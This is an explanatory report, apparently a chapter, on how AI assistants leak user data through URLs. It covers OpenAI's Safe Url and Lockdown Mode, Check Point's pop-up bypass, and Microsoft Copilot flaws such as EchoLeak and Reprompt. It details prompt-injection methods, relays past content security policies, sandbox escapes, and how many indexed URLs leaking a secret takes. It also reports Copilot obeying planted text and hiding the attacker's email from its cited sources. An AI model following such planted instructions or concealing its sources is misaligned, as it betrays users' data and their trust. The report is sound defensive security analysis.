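On 28 January 2026, six weeks after fixing ZombieAgent, OpenAI published a general rule for loading web addresses. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler, a program that browses the web and records what it finds, has already seen that exact address in public. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the rule for general readers, and a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, accompanies it. By March, OpenAI was calling the control Safe Url.

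The ZombieAgent repair may already have relied on the same index. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news report from January 2026, says that under the December restriction ChatGPT could still open a link from an email if the user had supplied the link or if it appeared in a well-known public index. Punto Informatico mentioned only the first exception, but the second matters because attackers can also publish pages.

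### How the check works

The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. It finds addresses as a search engine does, by reading public pages. An address in its index therefore exists independently of any conversation, so OpenAI reasons that it is much less likely to contain a user's private data.

Before ChatGPT loads a page or an image on its own, OpenAI's software looks up the full address in the index. If the address isn't there, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning and waits. In the building firm example, the stranger's home page may well be in the index, but the same address with the firm's bid price added to the end will not be, because nobody has published that address.

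As with the earlier ban on altered addresses, encoding the data does not get it past the check.

OpenAI seems to use its ordinary search index for this. According to its help page *ChatGPT generated links*, the company scans websites to provide search results and uses the same knowledge to decide whether ChatGPT should ask about a link. In 2023, Rehberger speculated that ChatGPT might be using Bing's index. After reading the paper, he writes in Embrace The Red that OpenAI now has its own index and uses it to validate addresses.

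### Why OpenAI rejected a list of trusted domains

OpenAI gives two reasons for not simply relying on a list of reputable websites. The first is that a trusted domain may redirect the browser to another site, as bing.com did in Tenable's bypass.

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, lists some factors the older url_safe check appeared to weigh: trust in the domain, the subdomain and any parameters in the address, and the context of the conversation. These are judgements about reputation, and an attacker could keep trying hosts until one passed.

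Requiring an exact match makes redirects much less useful to an attacker, because the forwarding server can pass on only the URL it received, which anyone could have found. The rule also covers the Azure route in AgentFlayer, which needed no redirect, because an image URL with an API key appended is not a public URL.

OpenAI's second reason is warning fatigue. People visit many sites besides the famous ones, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, and users would learn to click through the warnings.

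Safe Url reduces this problem but does not remove it. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, so ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to those sites. A public crawler also cannot reach a company's intranet or a document shared by private link, so these links should presumably trigger warnings too, even though people use them at work every day.

The warning, headed "Check this link is safe", tells the user that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation. It displays the address and lets the user copy or open it. This works well when the address is readable. OpenAI's own example is a car-search link ending in "London", where any user can see that the link reveals their city. But an encoded name looks like the strings of characters in many ordinary web addresses, so the user would have to judge by the domain, a test OpenAI rejected as inadequate for its own software.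 Sending the agent to another site is safer because it does not depend on the user noticing anything.

### What the guarantee covers

OpenAI says the safeguards aim at "one specific guarantee": the agent should not quietly leak user-specific data "through the URL itself" when it fetches something. As worded, this guarantee does not cover links that the user approves, other information that a request reveals, or leaks that do not involve a web address.

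*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso in May 2026, shows that a request can reveal information about a user even when its URL contains nothing private. The researchers planted instructions on a web page and used Firefox's option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT added an image from the researchers' Amazon storage account to its summary, and the image loaded automatically, as did one behind a shortened link. The researchers' server recorded the user's IP address, browser type and when ChatGPT answered, which is enough to confirm that a particular target had read a particular page. They also made ChatGPT display a QR code. A victim who scans it opens the attacker's site on a phone, where the desktop browser's protections do not apply.

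Permiso reported this to OpenAI as data leakage, and the bug-bounty programme marked the report as a duplicate. Nothing from the conversation appeared in the image addresses, so the demonstration does not break OpenAI's guarantee as worded. It is unclear how the images passed the check. The crawler may already have seen them, since one of the test pages was in a public code repository, or ChatGPT may have treated the page text from Firefox as part of the user's message. Rehberger believes ChatGPT treats any address in a user's message as safe for the rest of the chat. If that explains Permiso's result, an attacker does not need to get anything into the index when someone summarises the attacker's page this way.

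Data can also leave without a page request. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), and whoever runs the domain's name server can see the names looked up there. Check Point Research used covert look-ups to get data out of ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era*. OpenAI patched that flaw on 20 February 2026, about three weeks after it described the URL rule. A check on page addresses does not cover these look-ups or entries that the assistant writes to a shared calendar.

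A page in the index may still contain harmful instructions, and the agent may receive different text than the crawler did. Tenable's test sites identified ChatGPT's browsing tool by the technical details it sent with each request and served the planted text only to that tool.

### How much an attacker can still learn

Suppose the car-search site in OpenAI's example has a public page for every city. If all of those addresses were in the index, ChatGPT could load the London page without asking the user, and the site would learn the user's city from the request. Schwartzman's age bands and ZombieAgent's alphabet also relied on a choice among ready-made addresses. Rehberger reports that OpenAI's paper highlights the version with one address per letter.

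An attacker now needs indexed pages whose visits he can log. Rehberger thinks that anyone with a sizeable blog probably already has 36, enough for every letter and digit. The planted instructions can assign a character to each page, so the URLs don't have to follow an alphabetical pattern. Creating the pages from scratch is also feasible. Tenable got a page for each letter into Bing's index, and OpenAI's crawler picked up one of Tenable's small test sites. The main extra work is preparation, because the crawler has to find the pages before the attack begins.

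An attacker with $N$ such URLs can extract at most $\log_2 N$ bits per request, by the same calculation used for Schwartzman's age bands. With 36 URLs, one for each lower-case letter and digit, a request carries about 5.2 bits, or one character. A random 20-character key made of those characters holds about 103 bits and takes 20 requests to extract. With $36^2 = 1{,}296$ URLs, one for each pair of characters, a request carries about 10.3 bits and the key takes 10 requests.

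Many secrets are much shorter than a key. If the stranger knows that the building firm's bid lies between £1 million and £2 million, there are about 1,000 possible prices to the nearest thousand pounds, and two requests to the 36 pages are enough to reveal which one it is. A single request is enough to reveal whether the firm is bidding at all.

Longer secrets are harder to extract because they take more requests, and every request has to succeed. If each request has an independent 95 per cent chance of arriving correctly, all 20 will arrive in about 36 per cent of attempts, and all 10 in about 60 per cent. The larger set of pages therefore makes the theft more reliable because it needs fewer requests. *Silent Egress* (2026) found a similar drawback to using more requests in a local test of an agent that previews web addresses. Splitting the secret across several requests evaded checks that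 look at each request separately, but it cut the study's leakage score by 73 per cent.

Leaking data by choosing among permitted links has also worked against Claude, a current product. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul used this method to extract a user's name, home city and employer, even though Claude's web tool blocked URLs the model had composed itself.

### Forbidding repeat visits and capping requests

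The agent could also enforce Rehberger's proposed ban on repeat visits by reusing a stored copy of the page. In Tenable's example, ChatGPT has to request the page for "l" twice to spell "Hello". If the second request never reaches the server, the attacker reads "Helo". ChatGPT may already do some of this. Tenable noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT answered without browsing again when asked about an address it had already opened. Rehberger had not recently tested whether OpenAI had adopted either measure.

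The restriction works well against an attacker with 36 pages and a simple alphabet. A random 20-character key contains 15 or 16 different characters on average, and only about one key in 750 has no repeats. The attacker would usually learn which characters occur and in what order they first appear, but not where the repeats belong.

Radware's numbered addresses get around this, but under Safe Url, all 720 addresses needed for a 20-character key must be public pages that the crawler has found. Setting these up takes more work than generating a list in an email, but a patient attacker could do it.

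An attacker with 1,296 pages hardly needs the numbering. Ten pairs of random characters are all different about 97 per cent of the time, so most keys would get through despite the ban. Even 36 pages are enough in theory. There are more ways to visit 23 different pages out of 36 in a chosen order than there are 20-character keys:

$$\frac{36!}{13!} > 36^{20}$$

This version would be fragile because the agent would first have to use arithmetic to convert the key into such an order, and the requests would have to arrive in sequence. But it shows that a ban on repeats adds only three requests to the theoretical minimum.

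A cap on the number of requests is a stronger limit. If the agent may make only $k$ requests to the attacker's pages, the attacker needs at least $36^{20/k}$ URLs to steal a 20-character key. The last column below also assumes a ban on repeat visits, with a separate set of URLs for each position.

| Cap on requests | URLs needed with repeat visits | URLs needed with a set for each position |
|---:|---:|---:|
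| 20 | 36 | 720 |
| 10 | 1,296 | 12,960 |
| 5 | 1,679,616 | 8,398,080 |
| 4 | 60,466,176 | 241,864,704 |

A blog could supply the pages in the first row, but with a cap of five requests, an attacker would need well over a million indexed pages. It is hard to decide what the cap should count. Deep Research normally opens many pages, so a limit of five in total would severely impair it. A limit for each domain would interfere less, but an attacker can register several domains. He could also spread the theft over several sessions if planted instructions remain in ChatGPT's memory. No cap above one would protect the building firm's bid price, because stealing it takes only two requests.

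OpenAI's reasoning supports some limit on how much an agent can send. Its March 2026 post compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its systems limit how much the worker can give away. Safe Url restricts the content of each request, but neither of OpenAI's two posts on the control mentions a cap on the total across requests.

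### Where OpenAI applies the check

According to the March post, Safe Url covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. It also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, the mode that ShadowLeak exploited. Including searches makes sense because a search query can also carry private text to another company.

OpenAI describes a similar approach for Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code, and for ChatGPT apps. There the agent can create and run small programs, which can communicate in more ways than by opening a page. OpenAI runs these programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to detect unexpected communication and ask the user for consent. The protection depends on how well the sandbox contains the program. Allan (2026) reports in *ChatGPTs ekstra sikkerhed er usikker* that Check Point later found that interactive previews in ChatGPT could open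 windows outside the sandbox's restrictions.

Rehberger still objects that each product team has to adopt the check. OpenAI's macOS app, for example, launched without url_safe. PromptArmor, a security company, describes another gap, in the platform where developers review the logs of applications built on OpenAI's models. In its example, an application blocks an answer containing a malicious image, so the user never sees it. When a developer opens the blocked conversation to investigate, OpenAI's log viewer displays the image. The image's address ends with the victim's data, which is the kind of address OpenAI introduced url_safe to stop in 2023.

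There is little independent evidence of how well Safe Url works. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports no leaks in 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, while a model accessed through OpenAI's API leaked in up to 100 per cent of trials. The researchers could not see inside the product and did not attribute the difference to any particular defence. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6 per cent. The model may have refused in those trials, in which case Safe Url had nothing to block. A more direct test would have ChatGPT build a harmless new URL and try to open it, and would be repeated in every product that can load one.

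## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and the flaw found in it

Even with Safe Url, an attacker can learn something from which of his public pages ChatGPT loads. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, prevents this by keeping ChatGPT off the live web. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company launched it on 13 February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

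Lockdown Mode removes features that could send data out, so its protection does not depend on recognising an attack or on how persuasive the planted text is. OpenAI calls the setting deterministic and says it turns some features off entirely because the company cannot give strong guarantees about them.

### What the setting turns off

The table shows the restrictions on a personal account, mostly as OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, describes them.

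| Capability | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Live web browsing | ChatGPT reads only cached pages, so results may be missing or out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Canvas | The user cannot let generated code use the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse |
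| Live connector access | Blocked |
| Connector write actions | Blocked |

These restrictions would have stopped the three 2025 attacks as published. AgentFlayer needed ChatGPT to display an image, ShadowLeak needed Deep Research, and ZombieAgent needed ChatGPT to open a series of live web addresses.

Cached browsing also stops the attacks that Safe Url leaves possible, because the attacker's server receives no request when ChatGPT reads a copy that OpenAI already holds. This works only if OpenAI fills the cache independently of the conversation, because fetching a missing page on request would itself send the attacker a signal. OpenAI says that browsing in Lockdown Mode sends no live requests outside its controlled network.

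With Lockdown Mode on, planted instructions can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. The mode also does not affect ChatGPT's memory. Personal users can turn it off for a single chat, so a note planted in memory during a protected chat could in principle take effect in an unprotected one. The list of restrictions does not mention links that ChatGPT writes into an answer for the user to click, so the user presumably still relies on Safe Url's warning for those.

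### Live and synced connectors

When Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts in June, it blocked live connector access and write actions but still allowed connectors that use synced data, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. A live connector sends a request to the connected service when the user asks a question. With a synced connector, OpenAI copies the content in advance and ChatGPT searches the copy.

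The difference matters because a live search sends its search terms to whoever runs the connected service. ChatGPT writes those terms, and planted text can influence them. The danger is small when Google runs the service and the mailbox is already in Gmail, but much greater when an unknown developer runs the connector. Searching a stored copy sends nothing to the service's operator. OpenAI gives this as its reason for treating indexes managed by workspace administrators as less exposed than live calls, but warns that these indexes can still reveal sensitive information.

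Synced data leaves two of the three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta in place. Willison (2026), in *5th June 2026*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because it targets the third, a way to send data out. In the building firm, the synced copy of the employee's files and mail may contain both the bid and the stranger's note about the tender. ChatGPT could read the note, follow it and find the price, but it could not open the stranger's web address. It might still give the employee a false deadline for the tender. If the stranger knew of a way to send data out that OpenAI had overlooked, they could use it to get the bid from the synced copy.

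OpenAI now describes the rule for personal accounts less precisely. The setting blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections", but OpenAI does not say on the help page whether synced data remains available. A user can test this by asking ChatGPT about an old email.

### Managed workspaces

In a managed workspace, such as a large company's, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role, assigns people to it, and chooses which apps and which actions within them those people may use. Because some critical work depends on apps, OpenAI does not make Lockdown Mode turn them all off automatically. If an employee also has another role that permits a restricted capability, the Lockdown Mode role takes precedence.

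OpenAI advises administrators on the risk of each choice:

- **High risk:** reading from or writing to any untrusted app, and writing to a trusted app when outsiders might see the result.
- **Medium risk:** reading from a trusted app, searching an index that administrators manage, and writing to a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result. OpenAI considers the last of these riskier than reading.

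The ranking of write actions has no low-risk category. It depends on who can see the result, which is the right test for data theft. For example, a comment that an assistant adds to a private ticket doesn't reach outsiders, but the same comment on a ticket that customers can read exposes its contents to them. Administrators may struggle to apply the test, because employees can change who sees a ticket or calendar after an administrator has approved the action.

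A trusted app such as Gmail can also contain untrusted text. An administrator who lets ChatGPT read mail and write to a shared calendar therefore restores all three conditions of the trifecta, even though both apps are trustworthy. Depending on the administrator's choices, an executive at a large company may be less protected than someone with a free account, although OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode with executives in mind.

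### Elevated Risk labels

On the same day, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for people who keep the riskier features on. The labels, which include a shield icon, mark certain network features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding assistant Codex. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, these features carry risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations", most commonly prompt injection. OpenAI may remove a label once it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

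The labels do not block anything. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the screen where a developer gives the assistant internet access and can limit that access to an allowlist of domains. Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access, so a developer who has turned on the mode in ChatGPT still has to choose these settings in Codex.

The label also affects the contract terms. OpenAI offers labelled features as optional early access, without the standard representations and warranties it gives for generally available services, so a company that turns one on accepts more of the legal risk as well as the technical risk.

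### A pop-up outside the sandbox

On 5 November 2026, the security company Check Point published a way to extract conversation text from ChatGPT while Lockdown Mode is on. The method used the HTML preview, which displays code for a web page as a working page inside the chat. OpenAI had added the preview in February, the same month it launched Lockdown Mode. Brinsa (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* that the preview was not on the published list of features that Lockdown Mode restricts.

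*Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026), a summary of Check Point's full report, describes how OpenAI had prepared for hostile code in a preview. The preview ran in two nested frames (web pages displayed inside another page). Both were sandboxed, so the browser restricted what their code could do. If the code tried to load something from outside, ChatGPT asked the user for approval.

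Pop-up windows had weaker protection. ChatGPT replaced the page's function for opening windows with a version that requested approval, but the sandbox still permitted pop-ups and let them escape its restrictions. Check Point's page created a frame inside itself, and that frame had its own unmodified version of the window-opening function. A window opened through that function was outside the sandbox and not subject to Lockdown Mode's restrictions.

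OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had removed both pop-up permissions from the outer frame. This is a better safeguard than replacing a function because the browser enforces the restriction on the outer frame and every frame inside it. Check Point retried the technique, and it no longer worked. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes the fix as server-side.

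Duggan found no CVE for the flaw, which is consistent with OpenAI's policy on server-side issues. He does not say when Check Point reported it, so we cannot compare OpenAI's speed with the 81 days it took to fix ZombieAgent. Check Point did not describe any criminal use of the flaw. The preview was about seven months old when OpenAI fixed the flaw, which limits how long anyone could have exploited it.

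### What Check Point demonstrated

The most serious demonstration used a malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. When the victim talked to it in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app for Windows and macOS, the custom GPT sent the victim's messages to Check Point's server. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* explains that the victim did not have to click anything because the app opened a window whenever a page requested one. Brinsa reports that in an ordinary browser, the victim first had to click inside the preview. OpenAI plans to close ChatGPT Classic on 30 January 2027.

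The Hacker News' headline, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), is accurate for the desktop app if the victim had already chosen to talk to the malicious GPT. TechRadar goes further and says in its headline that the researchers gained access to the "entire chat history". Duggan also writes of the whole chat history, but Clubic and Brinsa describe only messages that the victim exchanged with the malicious GPT. The narrower reading is safer because "chat history" can mean one conversation or everything in an account, and none of these sources describes the theft of older, unrelated chats.

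Check Point's other demonstrations showed ways to deceive the user. The attacker controlled the pop-up's title and content, but it kept ChatGPT's icon, so it could pass for a ChatGPT update and offer malware. In the desktop app, the victim still had to click to download the file. The researchers could also sign the user out and show a fake login page.

None of the scenarios in Duggan's summary involves a connector. The attack could start from a malicious prompt, a malicious GPT or a shared chat, but Check Point is not reported to have started it from an email in a synced inbox. Such an email might have led ChatGPT to write the hostile page itself, though that would be an additional step. The research shows that data could leave ChatGPT despite Lockdown Mode, but not that a stranger could steal a mailbox this way.

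Unlike ShadowLeak, this attack sent its request from the victim's own computer, so a company's web gateway could have logged or blocked it.

### A list that has to grow with the product

OpenAI had warned that Lockdown Mode could not guarantee safety and that "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" remained a risk. The HTML preview fits that description, but it was a new feature that ran code beside private conversations, and OpenAI could have turned it off in Lockdown Mode from the start. Lockdown Mode restricts a list of features, so OpenAI has to decide whether each new feature belongs on the list. Rehberger raised the same difficulty about Safe Url, which each product team has to adopt.

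Other flaws suggest that the places where ChatGPT runs code need particular scrutiny. About a week before Check Point published its findings, the security company Parameter Labs described a different flaw in the same preview. According to The Hacker News, an attacker could take over a victim's account if the victim opened a shared chat and clicked the preview once, because the attacker's code ran with access to the victim's logged-in session.

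Check Point had also found two ways out of the separate environment where ChatGPT runs programs, for instance to analyse a file. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a route to the public internet that could carry messages and uploaded files. This was the covert DNS look-up flaw that OpenAI patched a week after launching Lockdown Mode. The second route connected the environments of different users. InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in Check Point's test, an attacker's session made the victim's ChatGPT retrieve information from a connected Gmail account and pass it on while the victim's chat looked normal.

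It is unclear whether Lockdown Mode would have stopped either attack. Blocking live connectors should have prevented access to the Gmail account unless OpenAI held a synced copy. But the setting still lets ChatGPT work on uploaded files, and the environment that runs the code is not on OpenAI's list.

### Who should turn it on

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives the number of people who use Lockdown Mode. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*, refers to people who are eligible to turn the setting on, not those who have. Duggan lists the number of users who had it on as one of the unknowns about the Check Point flaw.

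How much Lockdown Mode limits a user depends heavily on what they use ChatGPT for. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the setting removes most of what makes the agent and research features useful. A lawyer who uploads contracts and asks for summaries would hardly notice, since uploads still work. An analyst who needs today's prices or asks ChatGPT to compare suppliers' websites would lose the main reason for using it.

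OpenAI recommends Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it. Willison concludes that if some people need it, ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect anyone against a determined attacker. He is right about the defaults, given what an attacker can still learn under Safe Url. But most people are unlikely to face an attacker who will prepare dozens of indexed pages to steal a short secret from them.

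Despite the Check Point flaw, Lockdown Mode is worth using for someone who handles valuable secrets and can do without live tools. It removes several routes that researchers have used to extract data, and an attacker who finds another can use it only until OpenAI fixes it. The employee preparing the building firm's bid could leave Lockdown Mode on and turn it off only for chats about public information, with her connectors disconnected and memory off. She should be most reluctant to turn it off when a task needs both her files and the live web.

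## Microsoft 365 Copilot: four exfiltration reports in fifteen months

Between June 2025 and August 2026, two security companies published four ways to get private data out of Microsoft's assistants. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found EchoLeak, and Varonis found Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. EchoLeak and SearchLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which employers buy and which can search a company's mail, files and chats. Reprompt and CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant. Headlines often use "Copilot" for both products.

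Only EchoLeak began with text planted in something that Copilot retrieved. The three Varonis attacks began with a link that the victim clicked, and they are mostly not indirect prompt injection in the strict sense.

### EchoLeak: an email addressed to a person

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The security news site Information Security Buzz reports that the fix was server-side and required nothing from users. The flaw was made public on 11 June. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Reddy and Gujral of George Washington University, who did not discover the flaw, later wrote an academic case study of it, *EchoLeak*. "Real-world" in their title means that the exploit worked on a product in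 use, not that criminals used it.

The attacker sends one email, and the victim never has to open it. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the email gets into an answer. For each question, Copilot retrieves only the passages that seem relevant, probably by comparing embeddings of the question with embeddings of the stored text. A short email about one subject would come up only for questions on that subject, so Aim Labs wrote a long one that repeated its instructions under headings such as onboarding and leave of absence. If an employee asked how much leave she had left, Copilot might have retrieved the attacker's email along with the staff handbook.

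Four layers of protection then stood between the email and the theft.

Microsoft uses a classifier to screen incoming text for what it calls cross-prompt injection attacks. Aim Labs worded the instructions in its email as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifier let the email through. A stricter classifier would have trouble telling such an email from ordinary ones, because business email is full of instructions to the recipient.

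Copilot deleted links to outside websites from its answers before the user could click them. Its filter recognised only one of the two ways to write a link in Markdown, the notation models use to format their answers. It caught links with the address directly beside the link text, but missed those with the address elsewhere in the document and a label pointing to it. Aim Labs had a working one-click attack using the second form.

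**Automatic image loading.** Markdown images use almost the same notation as links, and the filter had the same gap for them. Because images load automatically, the attack no longer required the user to click a link.

The **Content Security Policy** is a browser rule that lists the servers from which a page may load images. The browser doesn't request images from any other server, whatever the model wrote. Microsoft had used the same kind of rule to repair Bing Chat in 2023. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, so this layer blocked the image.

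### Relays on the list of permitted servers

The list had about 30 entries, nearly all of them Microsoft services. Aim Labs searched them for one that would fetch an outside address on request. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, had a function that did this to embed outside content, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Microsoft Teams had a similar function that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, and a Teams server then opened the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text.

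The browser had followed the policy exactly. A Content Security Policy is a deterministic defence, but it controls only which server the browser contacts, not what that server does next. In AgentFlayer, the attacker rented space on a trusted host and read its logs, while in EchoLeak, the trusted host forwarded the data to the attacker.

The email also included an instruction, worded as if for a human reader, never to refer to the email, for compliance reasons. Copilot followed it and left the email out of the sources listed under the answer, so the employee would have had little reason to look for it.

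Anything in the model's context could leak this way, including earlier chat messages and files that Copilot had retrieved. Ravia writes that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. He also claims that EchoLeak was the first zero-click flaw of its kind. The claim rests on the victim never having to point the assistant at the malicious text, whereas the victim of AgentFlayer did so by uploading a file. Willison (2025) thought it less novel, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

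Ravia proposes calling the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an email from outside the company got the model to use data from inside it. The rule on dropping privileges that David C relays is meant to prevent this. Ravia wants defences that look for the violation itself instead of suspicious wording. His company developed such a product, so he has a commercial interest, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest. The wording of the EchoLeak email was unremarkable. The sign of an attack was a request, in a message from outside, for the most sensitive item in everything else the model could see.

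### Microsoft's account of its layers

In July 2025, a month after Aim Labs published its report on EchoLeak, Microsoft described its defences against indirect prompt injection in a post. The post doesn't discuss EchoLeak, but the case is a good test of those defences.

The outermost layer marks untrusted text through Spotlighting and carefully written standing instructions. Microsoft concedes that each form of Spotlighting involves trade-offs between ease of use, protection and the quality of the model's work. Ravia does not list Spotlighting among the safeguards that Aim Labs bypassed, so it is unclear whether Copilot applied it to email at the time.

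Prompt Shields, the classifier, comes next. When it detects an injection, the application has to block the text or take another defensive action. The alert can also go to Microsoft's security console, where the company's analysts can connect it with other signs of an attack. None of that happens if the classifier misses the email, as it did with EchoLeak.

When its other defenses fail, Microsoft relies on deterministic blocking of known exfiltration routes. It gives the image flaw that Rehberger reported as an example, and says it took similar steps against other techniques, such as the generation of certain untrusted links. Microsoft compares this to protections in ordinary software that are meant to stop attackers from exploiting the programming errors that remain. EchoLeak got past two such blocks. The link filter had an error, which Microsoft could correct. The image rule worked as designed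 but was insufficient, because some of the permitted servers would contact any address they were given.

Permissions limit what a successful attack can reach. A company can label a file as sensitive and use a data loss prevention policy to stop Copilot from summarising it. Such a policy would not have stopped EchoLeak, but it could have kept the building firm's bid out of the model's context. It works only if Copilot applies it correctly. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* reports that a flaw, since fixed, let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies, with no attacker involved.

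Finally, Copilot asks for the user's consent before certain actions, but loading an image was not one of them.

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, guidance for organisations that build their own assistants, describes further defences. Software can check whether an agent working through several steps drifts from its original plan, block risky sequences of tool calls, or have a second agent audit the first. Organisations can also grant privileges for one task and then withdraw them. The guidance lists drawbacks, including slower answers and legitimate actions blocked by mistake. It does not specify which of these measures Microsoft uses in Copilot.

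### Reprompt and parameter-to-prompt

All of those layers depend on the software identifying which text came from outside. The Varonis attacks began with outside text that Copilot treated as the user's own.

Many AI assistants accept a question in the web address, after the site's name, and put it in the chat box when the page opens. This is useful for bookmarks and for buttons on other websites. It becomes a flaw, called parameter-to-prompt, when the assistant treats text from someone else's link as the user's own request. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) notes that researchers had already described the technique in ChatGPT and in the search assistant Perplexity.

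In a parameter-to-prompt attack, the attacker's words arrive in the user's message rather than in an email or web page, as they would in an indirect injection. The software mislabels the text as the user's before the model sees it, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would follow the attacker's instructions. Spotlighting doesn't help either, because it marks only content that the software treats as external.

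Reprompt used such a link to Copilot Personal. Once the victim clicked, Copilot ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's logged-in session, and the theft continued even if the victim closed the tab. The prompt asked Copilot to open a web address with personal details in it. Varonis had to get past two safeguards. Copilot usually opened an address only when given a good reason, so Varonis presented the request as a puzzle that the user needed help with. Copilot could also remove sensitive data from the address first, but it did so only for the initial request, so Varonis told it to do everything twice and compare the results. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, only the second request included the phrase. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check for speed.

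The attacker's server could answer each request with the next instruction, so anyone who inspected the link saw only the first one. Only the later instructions were indirect prompt injection in the strict sense, because they arrived in material Copilot had fetched, while the first was in the link itself.

Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers extracted the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The attack, called Reprompt, needed no connectors, and Varonis says Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected. According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft patched it 135 days later, on 13 January 2026. Varonis' post does not list a CVE.

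### SearchLeak: an image that loaded too early

Five months later, the same kind of link worked on the business product. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that finds material in a company's mail, calendars and files. The researchers write that they were surprised the technique worked there, because business products are supposed to have extra safeguards. The link led to a real Microsoft domain, so filters that look for suspicious websites would not flag it.

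The attacker's prompt made Copilot find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. To guard against dangerous formatting, Microsoft had Copilot wrap its output in a code block, which makes a browser display an image instruction as plain text. This covers every notation for an image, so in principle it is a better safeguard than the link filter that failed in EchoLeak.

But Copilot added the code block only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, and the browser acts on each piece as it arrives, so the browser processed the image instruction and sent the request before the code block appeared. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Varonis recommends cleaning each piece of output before the browser displays it.

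The Content Security Policy still kept the browser from contacting the attacker directly, but it permitted bing.com. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given address, and a Bing server fetches that picture to run the search. The image request to Bing contained the attacker's address, with the email title in it, and Bing opened that address. This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request on their behalf. EchoLeak had used Teams in the same way. Bing was already on the list of permitted servers that Aim Labs published in June 2025. Tenable had also used a bing.com address to get past ChatGPT's url_safe check, though by a different method.

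SearchLeak reached company data. Varonis's published prompt took only an email title, but a title can contain a login code, and Varonis points out that Copilot Search can also find meeting notes, salary files and acquisition plans that the victim can access. The attack chain used no planted email or document, so SearchLeak is not an indirect prompt injection in the strict sense.

Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), its advisory for CVE-2026-42824, on 4 June 2026, eleven days before Varonis' post. The advisory states that Microsoft had already fully mitigated the flaw and knew of no exploitation. It does not describe the fix, so customers cannot tell whether Microsoft changed the handling of links, the timing of the code block, Bing's place on the list, or all three. Varonis' post does not give the date of its report.

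### CoSnitch: a second way to run the link

Varonis reported CoSnitch, another vulnerability in Copilot Personal, in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that the text in a link now only filled the chat box, and the user still had to press Enter to send it. A second, undocumented setting in the link removed that step.

The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot. They asked it how to run a prompt automatically, and it answered that this was impossible. When they kept asking why, one of its refusals named both the setting and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. Varonis doesn't explain where the model got this information. A model can easily invent details about its own software, but these proved accurate when the researchers built the link and the prompt ran.

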